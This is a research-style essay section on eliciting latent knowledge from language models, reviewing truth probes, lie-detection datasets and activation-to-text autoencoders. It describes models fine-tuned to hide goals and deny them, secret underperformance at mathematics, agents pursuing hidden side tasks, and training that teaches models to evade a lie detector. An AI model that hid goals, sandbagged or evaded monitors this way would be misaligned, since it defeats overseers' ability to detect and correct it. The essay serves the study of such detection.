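Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how much factual knowledge models encode beyond what their outputs express. For each question, they score a set of candidate answers and define knowledge as the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

$$K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(a^{+},\,a^{-})} \mathbb{1}\left[S(a^{+}) > S(a^{-})\right].$$

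Here $N$ is the number of pairs and $S$ is a scoring method. External methods use only output probabilities, such as the probability that the model writes the answer, or P(True), the probability that it calls the answer true. The internal method is a linear probe on the model's activations for the question and answer together. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal method gives a clearly higher $K$ than every external method.

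The researchers asked Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B roughly 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they collected the model's most likely answer and 1,000 random samples. A language model judged which answers were correct, and the researchers added the reference answer when the model being tested had not produced it. They trained the probe on other questions, mostly ones the model could answer.

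The probe had a higher $K$ than any external method for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40 percent, ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. P(True) was always the best external method, so the models could verify some answers that they were unlikely to write. Unlike P(True), the probe also had the advantage of having learned from labelled examples.

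One question is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table gives Gemma's scores.

| Candidate | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
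| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **$K$** | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs, and the probe ranks the right answer higher in all eight. Gekhman and colleagues call this perfect knowledge, but ranking the right answer first is weaker than representing it as true. The probe gives its top answer a probability of only 0.465, so a cut-off of 0.5 would reject all six candidates.

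In 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. In 9 percent, the model never produced the reference answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate once the researchers had added it. The figure was 7.2 percent under stricter conditions, which also required the model to give that answer a probability below 1 percent. Chance could explain some of these cases if there were few candidates, since a random ranking of one right answer and four wrong ones puts the right one first a fifth of the time. But the right answers in the probe's training data were ones the model had readily given, so this training would not obviously lead the probe to favour answers that the model never writes.

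For ELK, the most important result is that the researchers could use little of this knowledge. The models' most likely answers were right 21.2 percent of the time. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7 percent, and adding the reference answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0 percent. More than three quarters of the total gain therefore depended on someone supplying the right answer, which limits how useful such a probe is when nobody can propose that answer.

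The probe also reads activations that the model computes after the candidate appears. Seeing "Volvo Buses" may trigger an association that the question alone does not, much as people can recognise names they cannot recall. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the models were withholding these facts.

### What more training data can fix

Herrmann and Levinstein's early tests of truth probes on LLaMA 30B, an older Meta model, are the best-known case against reading beliefs this way. Their probes failed on negated sentences, as described earlier. Even probes trained on scientific facts, company statements and negated company statements did poorly on negated scientific facts.

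They also tested contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels. If a probe gives a statement probability $p^{+}$ and its negation $p^{-}$, the method minimises the average of

$$(1 - p^{+} - p^{-})^2 + \min(p^{+}, p^{-})^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second term keeps the probe from giving 0.5 to every statement. The probes came close to satisfying both requirements but classified only 50 to 57 percent of statements correctly, where 50 is the lowest possible score. The formula is not specific to truth, since any property that a statement has and its negation lacks can satisfy it.

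Later work has answered part of this criticism. Mendozza and Søgaard, and separately Ying and colleagues, trained probes on more varied data, and these probes generalized much better. The original failures therefore don't show that language models lack a general representation of truth.

Herrmann and Levinstein's other objection still applies. Researchers can label only statements they are sure about, and among most of these, the true statements are also the ones that are widely believed and found in textbooks. A probe that had learned "widely believed" instead of "true" would be a human simulator on a small scale, and more examples of the same kind would not reveal this. The training or test data would have to include statements that most people get wrong but the researchers get right. Even those would not cover the hard case of ELK, which consists of questions that the researchers get wrong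 too.

### Probes for statements the model believes false

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on a much larger and more varied dataset. Their target is a knowing falsehood, a statement that the model believes is false, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone. They count a model as believing a claim if any of these conditions holds:

- The context contains clear evidence for the claim, such as a tool result that states it.
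- The model states the claim with high probability once the researchers remove a pressure or incentive from the prompt.
- The model performed well in training in a way that required it to internalise the claim.

These conditions don't involve activations, so researchers can test a probe against them without assuming what the probe is supposed to show. But they are an imperfect definition of belief. The household agents that kept looking for a knife they had already found would count as believing the observation they ignored. A model persuaded by a user might count as still believing its original answer, because it would return to that answer if the user's message were removed.

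The dataset has 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups. Most end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" Both the original answer and the reply can be honest or deceptive, so the probe can't simply learn to recognise "Yes". The transcripts reveal nearly all the falsehoods in the training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested whether the probes could detect falsehoods that the transcript does not reveal.

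In one setting, models were given a hint pointing to a different answer on multiple-choice questions they had answered consistently in ten neutral attempts. Probes had to distinguish cases where the model followed the hint from cases where it kept its answer. The best probe scored close to the maximum on all but the smallest models, but this is weaker evidence that it reads a belief than it seems. Both kinds of transcript contain the same hint, so whether the answer matches the hint may be enough to separate them. The hint could also have persuaded the model, since one follow-up question describes it as an "answer key".

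The stronger test used eight versions of a Qwen model, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The same denial can be a lie from one version and honest from another, so no one could tell which it is from the text alone. The probes' AUROC was 0.904 to 0.997 on five versions, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on the last.

But the models' output probabilities revealed about as much. After a denial, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked, "Did you respond truthfully?" and calculated

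$$\log p(\text{No}) - \log p(\text{Yes}).$$

This score had a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight versions, compared with 0.908 for the best-documented probe. A model can answer "Yes" whether or not a lie came before, and still give "No" a higher probability after a lie. The probe did better in some smaller models and in monitoring agents. But on hidden goals, the results give little evidence of knowledge that can be found only in activations.

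A more practical test of the probes used SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated workplaces in which some agents had instructions to complete a hidden side task. The best probe scored 0.987 at identifying steps toward that task, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. Some of the probes' advantage may come from having more information, because they read activations shaped by everything the agent had read, including its system prompt, which the text monitors could not see.

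The failures show how hard it is to judge a probe without a known answer. The model version that scored 0.63 had learned to secretly underperform at mathematics. When the prompt included an example of this behaviour, the score rose to 0.93. Hollinsworth and colleagues take this and other checks as evidence that the model may not have believed it had this goal until it saw the example.

Another version promoted a fictional company, Bird Labs, to enterprise customers but behaved normally with free users. The probe detected 94 percent of its false denials to enterprise customers and 2 percent of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the persona for free users may "believe" it has no hidden goal.

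That could be right, and it fits the evidence that a model's role affects probe readings. But if researchers explain every miss by saying the model lacked the belief, they can't learn from misses. Here the training procedure gave a separate reason to expect a belief. In the hard case of ELK, a low reading could mean that the model was honest, that it had no view, or that the probe had failed, and there would be no label to show which.

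### Asking a model about its earlier state

A follow-up question also changes the model's state. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* uses a guessing game to illustrate this problem. The prompt tells a model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Later, the user asks which number it chose.

Suppose the researchers repeat the game and use random sampling only for the final answer, so that every run is identical until then. If the model says 7 in one run and 3 in another, it cannot have already chosen 7 in the first and 3 in the second, because its state before answering was the same in both. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* calls the mistake of inferring an earlier choice from the later answer "deferred commitment". Removing the randomness doesn't avoid the mistake, because the question itself gives the model new text to process.

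The same concern applies to probes that read the tokens of a follow-up question and its answer, as Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes often do. When asked "Did you respond truthfully?", the model may evaluate its earlier statement for the first time. The probe would then detect a judgement that had no part in producing the statement. The probe could still be a useful lie detector, because monitoring requires only a correct verdict, even if the model reaches it after making the statement. But it would not show that the model knew the statement was false when making it.

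How serious this is depends on what other evidence is available. The models with hidden goals acquired them in training, before they were asked any questions. In the hint experiment, ten consistent answers establish the model's original view. There is no such evidence in the guessing game, or in a conversation where a user wants to know whether a model privately doubted what it said.

A probe that reads only the tokens up to the end of the original answer avoids this problem, because the follow-up question cannot change those tokens' activations. The probe may be less accurate, but a positive reading would be better evidence about the model's state before that question.

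### Translating activations into text

A probe tests for one thing that researchers chose in advance. Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language, so they might reveal something nobody thought to look for. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes the kind of oracle that Jo used on the car-wash question. These oracles can answer questions unlike those they were trained on.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that does not need questions with known answers. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation vector $h$ into a description $z$. Another, the reconstructor, turns the description back into a vector $\hat{h}(z)$. Training rewards the pair for making

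$$\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2$$

small. A description does well if it contains enough information to recover the activations.

During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where these descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being evaluated, although it had not said so. They corroborated the findings with other methods. This is close to the goal of ELK because nobody had to label the model's beliefs first.

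However, the objective does not require the descriptions to be true. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) points out that repeating the original text word for word would also help the reconstructor. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the verbalizer first learns from Claude's summaries of the preceding text. It therefore begins by imitating what another reader would say about the text, which is uncomfortably similar to what a human simulator does.

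*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a related problem, which is that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text. Its answer might be right even if the original model never drew that conclusion. This would not matter to someone who only wanted the answer, but it would make the oracle useless for finding out what the model knew.

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether the descriptions contain knowledge that a model cannot report. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The activations may already have contained the answers, but the verbalizer is also a trained language model and might have worked out some of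 them from reconstructed text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so this test can reveal little unreported knowledge in stronger models.

Bazzani and Mossing also ran a test inspired by sycophancy. When a model repeats a user's false claim, an auditor wants to know whether it recognised the error or was confused. They gave Qwen3-8B a set of 31 multiple-choice questions, marking the right option in the first 30 and a wrong one in the last. When the model answered the last question wrongly, they removed the misleading mark and asked again to see whether the answer changed. A judge then read a description of the activations at the mark and tried to tell whether the mark had caused the error.

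Accuracy on this test rose early in the verbalizer's training and then stopped improving, and none of the researchers' changes to the method helped much, possibly because activations contain little information about what the model would have answered without the mark. Finding what caused an answer is a different task from reading a belief, and it may require removing the suspected cause and asking the model again.

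False descriptions are a further obstacle because an auditor can check claims about the input against the text, but has no such check for claims about what the model believed. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that false claims about the input do not become rarer as training continues, and *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that unsupported details increase even as the descriptions become more useful.

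Demand for these tools is growing because written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that turn activations into text. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough as a primary defence. They can provide useful warnings alongside other safeguards, but the absence of a warning is not enough reason to trust a model.

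### Training on a probe's output

If a probe can detect that a model is stating something it believes false, developers might use it to train the model to be honest. The danger is that the model learns to avoid detection instead. Suppose developers add a penalty for the probe's output to the ordinary training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

The penalty's gradient with respect to the activations is $\lambda\,\sigma(1-\sigma)\,w$, where $\sigma$ is the probe's output, so training pushes the activations away from the direction $w$. The model could reduce the penalty equally well by no longer making false statements or by continuing to make them while representing their falsehood in some other direction.

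Using the probe only to score finished responses removes this direct push on the activations, but training still reinforces whatever the probe misses. Suppose a probe catches 95 percent of lies, and the other 5 percent share a style it always misses. If lies earn a higher reward when undetected, the model can learn to lie in that style. The probe's accuracy before training is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy afterwards.

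Experiments suggest that either outcome is possible. Cundy and Gleave's 2025 paper, cited by Hollinsworth and colleagues, is titled *Preference learning with lie detectors can induce honesty or evasion*. Bazzani and Mossing found a milder form of evasion in a different setting. They used a language model as a judge, rewarding their verbalizer for true claims and penalising it for false ones. Applying this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague and heavily hedged, while applying it only for the last 50 steps made the claims more accurate without that effect. Their judge read text rather than activations, but the result shows how a system can satisfy a truth detector by saying less.

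Training that does not use the probe seems less likely to make it inaccurate. Pandey's training against sycophancy barely changed the probe's accuracy, and Jayabahu could still read the true bit from a model that had learned to lie to rivals. In both cases, the training rewarded what the model said and created no incentive to change how it represented the truth.

Developers can therefore train on answers they can check and reserve a probe for testing, but they also have to keep the probe out of their other decisions. If they discard every model the probe flags and retrain until one passes, they also select for models it fails to catch. The SmartVault has this problem even if nobody ever trains the predictor on the reporter's answers. If the reporter misses 1 percent of tampering plans and the system considers 10,000 of them, about 100 will go undetected, and the search can then choose whichever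 looks best on camera.
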